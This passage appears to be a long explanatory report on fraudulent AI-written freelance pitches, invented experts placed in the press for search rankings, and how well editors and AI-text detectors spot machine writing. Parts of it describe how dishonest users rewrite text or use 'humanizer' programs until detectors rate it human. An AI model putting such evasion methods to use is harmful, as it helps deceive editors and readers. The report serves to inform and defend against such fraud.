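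Opinion columns have a similar weakness, because a respectable argument may contain no facts that an editor could call someone to check. In June 2026 Stephan-Andreas Casdorff, a former editor-in-chief of the Berlin newspaper Tagesspiegel, admitted that he had used AI to write columns. A few days earlier the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung had learned, after publication, that a state premier's guest article was partly AI-generated. Both men are real and may well hold the opinions they signed. But readers did not know how much of the arguments the men had worked out themselves, and checking quotations would not have revealed it.

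Service articles, which give readers practical advice or recommendations, often contain quotations, but these tend to be so harmless that nobody has a reason to check them. If an article quotes a designer saying that a corner is a good place for a lamp, no reader will write in to dispute it, and the designer's office probably won't either. Goldiee's list of Black Twitter slang included the explanation that "brazy" is "crazy" with a b in place of the c. Hune-Brown wrote that it was impossible to say whether it even mattered if AI had produced such an article.

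### Asking the person quoted

When an article quotes people, contacting them catches most of these errors. Hune-Brown sent a few emails and got denials about three of Goldiee's articles, and NRC got seven denials about Vandermeersch's newsletter. Shambaugh would have quickly disowned the quotations attributed to him if Ars Technica had sent them to him. When the words supposedly come from a speech or a published text, opening the original is quicker. That would have been enough to catch the false quotations in the Poilievre and Berlingske cases, and those attributed to Shambaugh's blog.

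The editor should find a source's contact details independently. The Grind's false expert answered email promptly because the writer had supplied the address. A university switchboard or a company's own website is harder to fake. If the editor can find no independent trace of the person, the editor can ask the writer for a recording or for the messages that arranged the interview. Finding no trace is less conclusive for private people, many of whom have good reasons to be hard to find.

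The wording of the question also matters. If an editor had asked Augustin only whether she was happy with her quotation, she would have approved it. Asking when and how she spoke to the writer tests whether there was an interview. Even that would not have exposed the false Caroline Williams, who really had corresponded with the sources in the Science article.

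## Who is behind the false articles, and what they gain

An editor who spots a false pitch usually deletes it and never learns who sent it. Sarah Krichel, an associate editor at The Tyee in British Columbia, tried to find out.

### Three pitches to The Tyee

On 21 January 2026, three editors at The Tyee received pitches within three minutes of each other. Krichel reports that each pitch was about 140 words long, opened and ended the same way, and proposed a story about British Columbia that could have suited the site. None gave specific details. Each email had a different name at the bottom, and in a couple of them the sender had misspelled the name or reversed its order.

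The Tyee asked two of the senders for a portfolio. Both linked to the same website, where the articles carried yet another name. When the editors asked about this, the sender replied that he sometimes used a pen name. The site listed ten works, but only three links led to articles on media sites. Most of the others opened Google Docs, four of which were locked. The writer's phone number was a row of zeros, and one outlet's biography described him as a culture journalist while another's described him as a humanist science writer.

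Krichel guessed that a chatbot had written both the pitches and the portfolio, and free AI detectors also classified both as AI-written. She asked for a video call anyway, expecting nobody to come. A young man appeared four minutes late in what looked like a concrete basement full of computer equipment, but the sound failed and he soon hung up. On a second call he said he lived in Nigeria and worked part-time as a journalist and part-time as a web designer. He did not plan to speak to any sources for the story. He said the second email linking to the portfolio had not come from him and might have been a mistake. He also denied using AI in his pitches or his journalism, saying that "AI cannot be trusted fully", and then the screen went dark.

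His most useful answer was about sources, because The Tyee couldn't use a reported feature without interviews, whoever or whatever wrote it. His denial of AI use is impossible to check. The calls also don't show whether he told the truth about the second email. If he did, somebody else was using his portfolio and at least two people were involved. Otherwise, one man was posing as several writers.

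After dropping a suspicious draft, Jimmy Thomson of the National Observer found that its sender had used a name The Washington Post had connected to a series of AI-generated articles. Business Insider and other outlets had published and retracted those articles. The shared name suggests the same sender, but anyone can sign an email with a name they have seen in print.

### One person or a business

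Hune-Brown suspected for a time that "Victoria Goldiee" was one of a dozen bylines used by a content farm, perhaps in London or Lagos. He wrote in The Local that nothing in the editorial processes he had seen would have prevented that. Reading her older work persuaded him that she was one person.

The likely earnings fit his view fairly well. If Goldiee sold 40 articles in three and a half years at an average of $300 each, the total would be $12,000, or about $3,400 a year. That might be a useful income for one person but would hardly support a business. The number of articles and the average fee are both guesses, though, and a business could run many such names at once.

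Hune-Brown thinks the motive was probably money. During the phone call, he had also wondered whether the freelancer was a genuinely ambitious writer who had taken on more than she could handle. Both could be true, since many honest freelancers want both the fee and the byline.

Mathieu Lavigne of the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, was more cautious. He told Krichel that his group does not receive the emails, so it cannot comment on the senders' motives or investigate who they are. The senders might be coordinating with each other, pursuing a political agenda or trying to build a false portfolio. Editors who do receive the emails can tell little more, because a pitch about holiday rentals would read the same whatever the motive.

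Three of the senders whom editors got on a call said they were in Nigeria, Pakistan and Kenya, while Goldiee told Hune-Brown that she was in Toronto. Hune-Brown also heard from a social scientist who pays people small sums to take part in interviews. She suspected that many recent participants were reading out chatbot answers, and their internet addresses seemed to place many of them in Nigeria. These few cases, which include only the senders who agreed to talk, do not show how common such fraud is in any country or how many honest reporters there pitch the same editors.

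### What the outlets pay

Hune-Brown argues that a terrible American per-word rate can be "a pretty decent payday" for someone who lives where costs are low and uses a chatbot to write. The advertised fees make this plausible, but outlets have confirmed very few payments to false writers.

| Outlet | Fee | Kind of figure | Payment to the false writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrider | $1,000 per article | Published rate | Unconfirmed |
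| Dwell | From 50 cents a word | Published rate | Unconfirmed |
| Wired | From about $2,500 for long narrative features | Published rate, for which Blanchard's article may not have qualified | Unconfirmed |
| Business Insider | About $230 per commission | Press reports | Unconfirmed |
| Naked Politics | £75 | Actual fee | Confirmed |
| Index on Censorship | Undisclosed | None | Confirmed |
| Science | Undisclosed | None | Confirmed |

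The only confirmed fee of a known amount is the £75 (about $100) from Naked Politics, reported by Tobitt. A fake writer could hope to earn the advertised rates. Large publishers may also be harder to collect from, as Blanchard's trouble with Wired's payments system suggests.

### An illustrative hundred pitches

All the numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has published a false writer's acceptance rate. Suppose someone sends 100 chatbot-written pitches, editors accept 3 percent of them, and each article pays 600 dollars. Some editors will reject the draft or refuse an odd payment request, so suppose the writer has a two-in-three chance of receiving each fee. The expected income is:

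100 pitches × 0.03 × $600 × 2/3 = $1,200

If each pitch takes six minutes, the sender spends ten hours on pitches. Three articles at five hours each, including emails and revisions, add another 15. The sender makes 48 dollars an hour.

An honest reporter receives the same 600 dollars for one article and can count on being paid. She spends eight hours on pitches before an editor accepts one, then four eight-hour days on interviews and writing, so she earns 15 dollars an hour for 40 hours of work.

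The false writer's advantage depends on editors letting enough articles through. If editors accept only one pitch in 100 and the chance of payment falls to one in three, the sender can expect 200 dollars for 15 hours of work, or about 13 dollars an hour, which is less than the reporter makes. But someone who automates the pitching saves ten of those hours and makes 40 dollars an hour. Catching most false articles might therefore deter only the people who type each email themselves.

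### Experts invented for search rankings

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets That Shill Crypto*, describes supposed freelancers who promoted particular cryptocurrencies in outlets including Forbes and HuffPost. A favourable article there could be worth far more to the owner of a coin than any freelance fee. It is much harder to show who arranged such an article than who might gain from it. Two agencies named in connection with the four writers whom Press Gazette questioned in September deny employing them, according to *Press Gazette finds four more crypto writers it cannot verify exist* (Rijo, 2026).

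Companies can also get into the news by inventing an expert for a real journalist to quote. A journalist who needs comment posts a request on a service such as ResponseSource or Qwoted, which passes it to public relations people. They send back a free, ready-written quotation. If the journalist uses it, the article names the expert and the company, and sometimes links to the company's website. Search engines treat a link from a respected news site as a sign that the linked site is worth showing, so the company may appear higher in Google's results and attract more customers.

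A real expert would work just as well, but some businesses have trouble finding one. Emma-Elizabeth Byrne, director of publishing at Gentoo Media, told Press Gazette that a flower shop can easily find people to put their names to its content, but casinos and gambling sites struggle. Byrne had explained how to create fake people in a talk called "Fake EEAT Till You Make EEAT" at a 2025 conference on search rankings. EEAT stands for experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust, the qualities Google says it looks for in a website.

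In May 2025 Google changed its guidelines to penalise sites with invented author profiles. Waugh (2025) reports in *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts* that Byrne took this as proof that such profiles improve a site's ranking, whatever Google says. The change is weaker evidence than that, because Google could object to fake profiles even if they don't improve rankings. But companies only need to believe the profiles work to keep paying for them.

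Press Gazette began exposing these experts in April 2025 with *Virtual reality* (Waugh, 2025). For years, newspapers and magazines had quoted Barbara Santini, supposedly a young psychologist in London, on topics from white lies to how often to change a pillow. Her main online presence was on the website of Peaches and Screams, a sex toy shop. She said she could not take calls, did not provide her qualifications, and threatened legal action through her solicitors, who never got in touch.

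Waugh at first did not say whether Santini existed, but by June he was reporting that she did not. A former employee of the shop told him that staff knew some of its other experts were fictional, including Dr Charlotte Cremers, whom newspapers had quoted on health. The employee said only that Santini was never available for calls or meetings and that there might be something unusual about her, so his account is stronger evidence against Cremers than against Santini.

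Academized, an essay-writing company, also admitted using a false name and picture. Its "Rebecca Leigh" had offered journalists comment on avocados, employee benefits and music streaming. She stopped replying when Waugh asked for a photograph of herself with a hand in front of her face, which would have been difficult to generate with image software. The company said the persona belonged to a real writer whose anonymity it was protecting. Even if that is true, readers had no way of knowing whose expertise they were relying on.

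By January 2026 Press Gazette had a list of more than 50 experts who did not appear to exist but had featured more than 1,000 times in the British press. *Named* (Waugh, 2026) attributes more than 20 fake experts to three related home-improvement companies. The following month, *Faces of fakery* (Waugh and Ponsford, 2026) examined 250 articles from five British newspapers. In 24 of them, nearly one in ten, the expert did not exist, could not be found or had no name.

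That proportion does not apply to the British press as a whole, because Waugh and Ponsford chose newspapers that had already published fake experts, and their research partner searched for phrases such as "expert warns". Some of the people they couldn't trace may also be real. They have since removed a dating website's spokeswoman from their list of questionable experts, after the company defended her experience and said it had not supplied the photograph that raised suspicion.

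In a newer case, "Dr Eleni Nicolaou" appeared in the media more than 30 times within months. She was presented as an art therapist from Cyprus and the expert in residence at Davincified, which sells paint-by-numbers kits. Tom's Guide used her views on sunlight, Forbes on home offices, and Vice on the best wall colour for an anxious dog. In *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* (2026), Waugh reports that he found no sign of her practice and that her social media profiles led back to Davincified. His analysis suggested that AI had generated her portrait and much of her output.

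Most of this advice is unlikely to hurt anyone. But a psychology website also published Nicolaou's account of helping someone "finally feel their grief". A bereaved reader might reasonably have believed that this was a therapist describing work with a patient.

Invented experts are harder to catch than the false quotations in Goldiee's articles, because whoever supplies an invented expert's quotation will confirm it by email. A journalist who quotes an invented expert may also be honest.

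### How the request services responded

ResponseSource let Santini through because it checked the organisation that signed up but did not separately check each spokesperson. Tom Ritchie, president of the group that owns the service, said the organisation was genuine and also had real spokespeople. Once a journalist and a source were emailing each other, the service could no longer see what they wrote. Ritchie told Waugh, in *Publishers delete and amend stories based on dubious experts* (2025), that he planned to let journalists rate their sources so that others could see the warnings.

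He also said that about one response in 20 ends up in a published piece. At that rate, someone using a chatbot to answer 20 requests a day could expect about one mention a day, although poor answers would presumably be used less often.

Qwoted requires users to log in and sends their messages through its own servers. It disabled Santini's account soon after it was created, but Nicolaou later had a profile too, which Qwoted removed only in September 2026, after she had appeared in many publications. By then the company had banned hundreds of agencies, executives and experts. Waugh reports in *Journalist response platform plays ‘whack-a-mole’ against AI deluge of PR content* (2026) that it was dealing with at least 15 violations a day and turning away 50 would-be clients.

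Some of Qwoted's problem accounts belong to real people. Shelby Bridges, its head of user experience, described business owners who have an assistant answer journalists all day from the owner's account. The assistant knows nothing about the subjects and gets the answers from ChatGPT. An identity check would confirm that the owner exists, though the owner may never have seen the journalist's question. Dan Simon, Qwoted's chief executive, was surprised that some reporters did not mind real experts using a chatbot for their comments.

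Qwoted's terms forbid AI-written pitches, as Brooks explains on its help site, and the company built an AI detector into the service for both journalists and sources. Simon told Waugh that the company has since limited the detector for people sending pitches, because dishonest users had been rewriting their text until the detector rated it fully human.

Smaller services have the same trouble. When a colleague shared a link to Pressflow on X in October 2025, 37 people signed up within a couple of hours, and the service rejected 25 of them because it doubted they were authentic. *PR bodies launch campaign against fake experts after Press Gazette investigation* (Waugh, 2026) describes a joint campaign in which Britain's two main public relations trade bodies urged journalists to check both their sources and the PR people offering them.

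### Did newsroom cuts make outlets easy targets?

Hune-Brown blames a "degraded media environment" in which publishers have cut their fact-checkers and editors are overworked. Carmine Starnino of The Walrus speculated that the outlets that published Goldiee might have smaller teams, or staff too busy with ways to make money to edit properly. He said this in a conversation with Hune-Brown that The Local republished from The Walrus. Neither man gave staffing figures for any of those outlets.

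Journalists' accounts of their own work are better evidence. Rosie Taylor, a British freelancer, told Waugh that reporters are under huge pressure to write quickly and quote several experts on a wide range of subjects, so emailed comments make their work much easier. She now insists on a phone call unless she already knows and trusts the source. Banseka Kayembe, who runs Naked Politics, said that small outlets find checks difficult because their resources are limited. This is plausible, but she was explaining her own outlet's mistake.

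Others assign blame in ways that suit their own interests. Reach, which publishes the Mirror and Express, said its journalists had trusted databases and PR agencies to check their experts. Darryl Willcox, who founded ResponseSource and sold it in 2018, blamed "lazy journalists" for the spread of fake commentary. Both could be right, because a false expert gets quoted only if a service accepts them and a reporter doesn't call to check.

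More staff is not enough to keep false articles out, since Wired and The New Republic both had people to check facts and still published Blanchard and Stephen Glass. Staff cuts may still be a cause elsewhere, because an overworked editor is more likely to skip a check. To test this, a researcher would need to compare similar outlets with different numbers of staff and count how many false pitches each received and published.

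Editors can run short of time even without job cuts. Steve Dinneen received about 300 replies to one request for features. At five minutes each, he would have needed 25 hours just to read and consider them.

There is good evidence that some editors paid too little attention, but much less evidence that redundancies were the reason. An editor could have doubted the ten designer interviews in Dwell without a fact-checker's help, and Jacob Furedi saw through Blanchard while running a publication he had only just founded.

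## Whether editors and software can recognise AI-written text

Jacob Furedi and Steve Dinneen both grew suspicious of false pitches partly because of the wording. But nobody records how often editors delete honest pitches because of the same suspicion, so these successes may make editors look better at spotting AI than they are.

### The signs editors look for

The most popular sign of AI writing is stock phrasing, such as chatbots' overuse of "crucial" and "testament". In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), 53 percent of readers' explanations of how they had judged an article mentioned vocabulary. But chatbots learned these words from human writing. When the more experienced readers mistook a human article for AI, 31 percent of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the writer had used words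 like "delve" or "crucial". The overused words also differ between models. One reader who relied on them identified 29 of 30 articles by OpenAI's GPT-4o but only 24 of 30 by Anthropic's Claude, and mistook nine of the 30 human articles in the Claude round for AI.

Readers also noticed that AI articles kept listing exactly three things. Politicians and advertising copywriters do the same, and a user can tell a chatbot to stop. Russell and colleagues gave a more advanced model, o1-pro, a guide to the usual signs of AI writing and told it to avoid them. Readers then cited vocabulary in 42 percent of their correct explanations, down from 57 percent, but four of the five experienced readers still recognised most of the articles.

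Readers in that experiment, which used models from 2024, thought AI avoided dashes and took them as a sign of a human writer. Many editors now assume the opposite, which annoys Hune-Brown, who uses a lot of them. How often AI uses dashes depends on the model. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) told twelve models to write without formatting and found no em dashes in text from Meta's Llama models, but 9.1 per thousand words from GPT-4.1. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports that the share of medical preprints with an em dash in the discussion section roughly tripled after chatbots arrived, to almost one in five in 2025. This is decent evidence that more researchers are writing with AI, but it does not show which ones, since people used dashes before chatbots and some chatbot users delete them.

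Vagueness is another commonly cited sign of AI writing. Hune-Brown told Krichel that "extremely generic" writing is a red flag, although Goldiee's pitch was convincing partly because it contained so many specific lies. Dinneen writes in City AM that a desk head at a British tabloid sent him a press release too bland for a human to have written. But people write bland press releases too, and not all AI text is vague. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, had chatbots identify the models behind a set of news articles and explain their answers. The chatbots described OpenAI's models as hedging and staying generic, and Google's Gemini as inventing named sources and quotations. A vague pitch is a good reason to ask for names and places, whoever wrote it, but specific details should not reassure an editor much, because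 they may be invented.

The Grind's editors noticed a polished pitch followed by awkward emails. This is a better sign because the editor is comparing two pieces of writing from the same person. The contrast suggests that the sender had help with the pitch, but the help could have come from a chatbot or from a friend who corrected the English of a reporter working in a second language. The contrast also disappears if the sender uses a chatbot for the emails.

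### Experienced readers and everyone else

Hune-Brown no longer relies on style to recognise AI-written text. He told Carmine Starnino, in a conversation that The Local republished, that a year earlier he would probably have said human writing had something a chatbot could never recreate. He no longer thinks so, and expects the remaining giveaways to vanish, perhaps within months. He told Krichel that he does not count on his "Spidey senses" to recognise AI, and he now looks for evidence that the writer has talked to people and watched events. Starnino has instead moved towards experienced writers with a recognisable voice.

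Russell and colleagues provide the best evidence that some people can still recognise AI-written text. They tested people on five rounds of 60 articles, half of them from American publications such as The New York Times and National Geographic. A chatbot wrote the other half from the same headlines and subheadings. In the first round, four people who rarely used chatbots, or never used them for writing, labelled 57 percent of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52 percent of the human ones, so they were practically guessing. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. Five people who often used chatbots for writing caught 93 percent of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of all 300 articles.

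An editor working alone has no majority vote to rely on, and one of the five readers caught only 17 percent of the articles by o1-pro and none of those written to avoid the usual signs, because they took contractions and slang as proof of a human author. The group was also very small, and Russell and colleagues had recruited four of the five because their backgrounds resembled that of the first successful reader.

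Professional experience in a field does not seem to be enough to recognise AI-written text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews many experiments on this. In one, 63 university lecturers recognised 57 percent of AI-written academic passages and 64 percent of human ones. In another, eight spine surgery specialists could not tell which applicants' personal statements were AI-written. An editor with 20 years of experience may perform more like the lecturers than like the five readers who worked with chatbots regularly. Hune-Brown is therefore right to distrust his instinct, but AI text may still have a recognisable style.

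Quotations helped readers in the Russell experiment recognise some of the AI-written articles. About a fifth of the readers' explanations mentioned them, and one reader complained that in an AI article "every expert speaks the same way". An editor could look for this sameness in a feature like Goldiee's, with ten designers in it, but press offices also send out interchangeable quotations from real people.

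### How detectors work

Some AI detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model can calculate how likely it would have been to choose each word in the text. If the typical probability is one in 20, the text has a perplexity of 20. Chatbots tend to pick likely words, so their text tends to have low perplexity. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tested three detectors in June 2026, says GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness, which is how much the predictability varies through the text.

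Other detectors, such as Pangram and Originality.ai, learn from examples. Their developers train a neural network on large numbers of texts labelled human or AI until it separates them well. Pangram's developers also repeatedly look for human texts that the program wrongly flags as AI and use them in further training.

Most detectors give a text a score and label it as AI if the score reaches a set threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives (AI text labelled as human) but increases false positives (human text labelled as AI). Editors can't check the score against an original text, as they can when a plagiarism checker shows them a copied passage beside its source.

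Predictability is a risky measure because many people write predictably. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), low perplexity and burstiness are common in the writing of people whose first language is not English. Some people have similar worries about autistic writers, but the evidence so far is anecdotal. Error rates also vary widely between detectors. In *Style as a Confound* (2026), which tested detectors on academic texts from before ChatGPT, some wrongly flagged less than 1 percent of the texts as AI-written and others flagged nearly all of them.

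### Plain, polished and disguised text

The leading commercial detectors do very well on easy cases. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including 300 news articles, and had four chatbots write matching versions. Epoch AI used 495 passages by 99 established writers, all from before ChatGPT. It gave three newer models five passages by each writer and asked for a new piece in the same style, then used a simple request to have the same models write on the same subjects.

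Two other tests used text that people had written and AI had reworded. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, had chatbots tidy the grammar and flow of old reviews of scientific papers without changing the content. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, asked for a freer rewrite of 642 research abstracts, then ran the results through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" program for disguising AI text.

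| Text | Pangram | GPTZero | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human news articles, wrongly flagged | Under 0.1% | 1% | Jabarian and Imas |
| Human customer reviews of about 80 to 130 words, wrongly flagged | 0.5–0.8% | 1–2.4% | Jabarian and Imas |
| Human passages by established writers, wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | Epoch AI |
| AI text from a simple request, missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | Epoch AI |
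| AI text imitating a particular writer, missed | 10% | 11% | Epoch AI |
| Human reviews tidied by AI, labelled "AI" | 3.1% | 3.4% | Saha and colleagues |
| Human abstracts rewritten by AI, flagged | 64–80% | 38–49% | Karr and colleagues |
| AI rewrites after disguise, missed | 97–98% | 96% | Karr and colleagues |

The second row is the most relevant to pitches, because the ones The Tyee received were about 140 words long. Originality.ai did worse than the other two in Epoch AI's test. It wrongly flagged 19 of the 495 human passages, 16 of them fiction, and missed 18 percent of the imitations.

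The imitation results are also relevant to Starnino's preference for writers with a voice. Someone who steals a journalist's name, as the false Caroline Williams did, can also give a chatbot that journalist's articles to imitate. The detectors caught most of the imitations, but Pangram and GPTZero both missed about a quarter of the scientific ones.

The two tests of reworded text give very different results, partly because their instructions and scoring differed. Saha and colleagues told the chatbots to preserve the content and discarded any review that grew by more than a quarter. They counted only the label "AI", although both detectors also have a "mixed" label for partly AI-written text. Karr and colleagues required some changes and counted any score of 0.5 or more. How an editor treats "mixed" results therefore matters a lot. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*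 (2026), GPTZero's false positives on essays rose about tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence results also counted as AI.

Results on disguised text vary even more. Jabarian and Imas used a different humanizer, StealthGPT, and Pangram caught nearly all of the longer passages, while GPTZero missed around half or more in most categories. Saha and colleagues had a chatbot disguise AI-written reviews, and both detectors still marked most of them as "AI" or "mixed". An editor cannot know which method a dishonest writer has used. On Karr and colleagues' figures, a detector is far more likely to flag a reporter who has a chatbot improve her own draft than a fraudster who buys the right humanizer.

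Detectors can also fall behind when a new model comes out. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models released between 2023 and 2026 rewrite 4,000 old research abstracts. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed 6.5 percent of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 80 percent of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the newest model tested. Pangram has since replaced the version they used. Rewrites are probably harder to catch than articles a chatbot writes from scratch, so the 80 percent figure probably overstates how many fabricated features Pangram would miss.

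Editors can now also ask an ordinary chatbot whether a text is AI-written. In 2024 this was nearly useless. GPT-4o scored 55 percent in Desai and colleagues' test of who had written the prose, but the best current model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 94 percent. On a larger collection, Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each caught 97 percent of fully AI-written texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human texts, and Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works at Pangram, though its product performed about as well as Gemini.

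Unlike the specialised detectors, a chatbot can quote the passages that led to its answer. An editor can then examine its reasons, but they can be bad. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before chatbots. When it used that argument about texts in which AI had put a person's ideas into words, it judged the prose correctly only 35 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for such texts overall.

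### How many flagged writers are innocent

Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false accusations if few of the drafts are AI-written. Suppose an outlet checks 1,000 drafts, 100 of them AI-written, with a detector that catches 90 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flags 1 percent of human writing. The detector would correctly flag 90 drafts and wrongly flag nine.

| Machine-written drafts | Human drafts wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Innocent writers flagged | Innocent share of all flags |
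|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (10%) | 1% | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| 100 (10%) | 5% | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 10 (1%) | 1% | 9 | about 10 | 52% |
| 10 (1%) | 5% | 9 | about 50 | 85% |

The general formula is

innocent share = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + sp]

where p is the share of drafts that are machine-written, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is its false-positive rate. In the last row, an editor who rejected every flagged writer would turn away about five honest people for each user of AI. The detector is exactly as accurate there as in the second row, and only the mix of drafts has changed.

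The best detectors wrongly flag far fewer writers. Nakajima and Mizuno measured a false-positive rate of one in 5,000 for Pangram. At that rate, even if only ten of the 1,000 drafts were machine-written, about 2 percent of the flagged writers would be innocent. But the measured rate is based on a single error, so the results are also compatible with a rate of about one in 900, which would make 11 percent of the flagged writers innocent. These rates come from tests on published research abstracts, which may be quite different from a beginner's draft in a second language.

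Nobody knows p for an editor's inbox. The Grind's editors suspected seven of about 24 accepted pieces, or 29 percent. If they were right and that share were typical, the detector in the example would be wrong about 3 percent of the writers it flagged at the lower false-positive rate and 12 percent at the higher one. An outlet that deals mostly with writers it has known for years would have a much lower p, so it should take a flag less seriously.

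An editor can make a detector's flags more reliable by checking only drafts that already look wrong, since a larger share of those are likely to be AI-written. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives an example of a detector that catches 95 percent of AI essays and wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones. Only about 16 percent of its flags are correct if one essay in 100 is AI-written, compared with 95 percent if half are.

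### The National Observer's five detectors

Jimmy Thomson's experience at Canada's National Observer fits this pattern. He had posted a call for pitches on Bluesky, as Hune-Brown had, and received an unusual number of replies. One proposed a feature on how Airbnb and other short-term rentals were straining infrastructure and ecosystems in rural Indigenous territories, "from Tofino to Haida Gwaii to Prince Edward County". The sender seemed to Thomson to know the publication well. He had never heard of the writer but did not want to hold that against a newcomer. He assumed from the detail in the pitch that the writer lived in Canada, and he assigned the story.

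Prince Edward County was an odd choice for a list of Indigenous territories. It is a district of wineries and beaches in southern Ontario, while Tofino and Haida Gwaii are on the coast of British Columbia and have large Indigenous communities. A person could have made the same mistake, but it was a reason to ask how well the writer knew these places.

When the weak draft arrived, Thomson put it through five detectors. Krichel reports that they identified 80 percent of the draft as probably AI-generated, and he killed the story. That figure is a share of the text, not the probability that the writer cheated. Krichel does not name the detectors or say how closely they agreed.

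Five detectors are better than one only if the editor looks at how many agree. Suppose each wrongly flags 1 percent of human drafts, and their mistakes are unrelated. At least one of the five will then flag about 5 percent of human drafts, so an editor who acts on any single flag will wrongly suspect more writers than an editor with one detector. Nakajima and Mizuno found the same effect when they combined 23 detectors of their own, each with a 1 percent false-positive rate. Together these flagged 12 percent of human abstracts.

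Agreement between unrelated detectors is much stronger evidence than a result from one detector. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared two detectors on 1.77 million human-written web pages. Both wrongly flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. But two detectors from the same developer tended to miss the same AI texts, so adding a related detector helps less. Even good detectors disagree fairly often. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram and GPTZero gave different answers on 118 of 1,000 articles.

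Thomson had good reason to kill the story whatever the detectors showed, because it had no characters or named sources and needed to be reported again. He learned from the scores that sending it back for revision would probably be a waste of time.

Other journalists are divided about the software. Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) describes Pangram as popular in the profession. But Mathieu Lavigne of the Media Ecosystem Observatory told Krichel in May 2026 that current detectors are "not extremely reliable", and Krichel writes that editors have no definitive tool and often must use their own judgement. Lavigne's description is too harsh for the best detectors on ordinary chatbot text, but it is fair for reworded and disguised text and for many weaker programs, including some of the free ones an editor may try first.

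### What a score can justify

A detector estimates whether AI wrote the text, but an editor worried about another case like Goldiee's needs to know whether the interviews happened. If a reporter interviews six people and has a chatbot write up her notes, a detector could correctly flag the article as AI-written even though the reporting is sound. A fraudster can also invent six interviewees without using AI.

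In at least two cases, AI-detection results would have misled newsrooms about whether a story was accurate. Press Gazette reported that Wired tried two detectors on Blanchard's false article and both passed it. At Science, a Pangram analysis after publication indicated that the person posing as Caroline Williams had relied heavily on AI for the pitch and first draft of a story that Columbia Journalism Review calls accurate. Running the same analysis before publication would have given the editors a good reason to insist on a phone call, but it would not have shown them that the writer was an impostor.

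A high score from an AI detector justifies asking the writer for notes and recordings, or contacting the people quoted. It is not enough evidence to accuse a freelancer of inventing interviews or to tell other editors that the freelancer is a fraud. Editors should still check quotations when the score is low, because a detector will correctly classify a fabricated quotation as human-written if a person made it up.

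## What Press Gazette's record of AI mistakes shows

Press Gazette's tracker lists frauds like Goldiee's alongside other ways AI has embarrassed news outlets. Tobitt, who compiles it, had 12 entries in April 2026, and the version of 13 October has 33. Each entry summarises one case, using reporting by Press Gazette or another outlet and the apologies that followed. Readers can email Tobitt about missing cases, but the page doesn't explain what qualifies. Its introduction calls the contents "the main cases", while a heading calls them "every confirmed case". Neither description is quite right, because nobody has confirmed that Goldiee used AI, and Press Gazette has left out several of its own stories.

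Fifteen of the 21 entries added since April are about cases from May onwards. The other six are about older cases, four of them at outlets in Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway. The April version had no entries about outlets publishing in languages other than English.

Tobitt lists the cases by date and does not group them, so the categories below are not Press Gazette's.

| Kind of case | Entries | From 2026 | Examples |
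|---|---|---|---|
| Outside contributors with false identities or false reporting | 8 | 4 | Goldiee, Blanchard, Robson |
| Named writers who used AI in their text | 7 | 5 | Guest columnists at the Financial Times and The Wall Street Journal |
| AI errors in the work of established newsrooms and journalists | 6 | 4 | CNET, Berlingske |
| Publishers' own false or misassigned bylines | 5 | 3 | Sports Illustrated, Brown Brothers Media |
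| Chatbot remarks left in the text | 3 | 3 | The Telegraph, Bristol Live |
| Fake experts | 2 | 1 | Eleni Nicolaou |
| Images | 2 | 1 | Thai police officers |
| All | 33 | 21 | |

Some entries could fit another category. The Chicago Sun-Times reading list counts here as a named writer's work because a real freelancer produced it with AI. A book list in the Dutch edition of Harper's Bazaar is in the same category. If both counted as newsroom errors, that group would be as large as the group of false contributors. Either way, false contributors make up only about a quarter of the list. In most of the other cases, the outlet knew who had produced the work or had produced it itself.

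The entries also vary in scale, from almost 100 articles that OpenAI traced to Iran to one paragraph at the end of a Facebook post. In the entry on Science, Tobitt reports a second stolen name. The finance journalist Ruth Jackson-Kirby found her byline on FinanceBuzz articles she had not written, beside her real work history and an AI-generated photograph of somebody else. Tobitt also reports that Science paid its impostor £1,000 and is trying to get it back, so the £75 from Naked Politics is not the only known fee.

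### Publishers that invented their staff

The oldest case of this kind dates from 2023, when Futurism exposed fake product reviewers at Sports Illustrated. The magazine's publisher, Arena Group, said its supplier, AdVon Commerce, had assured it that humans wrote and edited every article. Two people told Futurism otherwise. A passage from Futurism's investigation of AdVon, reproduced on downes.ca, describes a training video in which a manager opens a list of the best yoga mats. The byline is Damon Ward, one of the magazine's fake writers, and the field for the article's source contains the word "AI". The passage is hard to reconcile with AdVon's assurance, though it does not establish that this list ran in Sports Illustrated.

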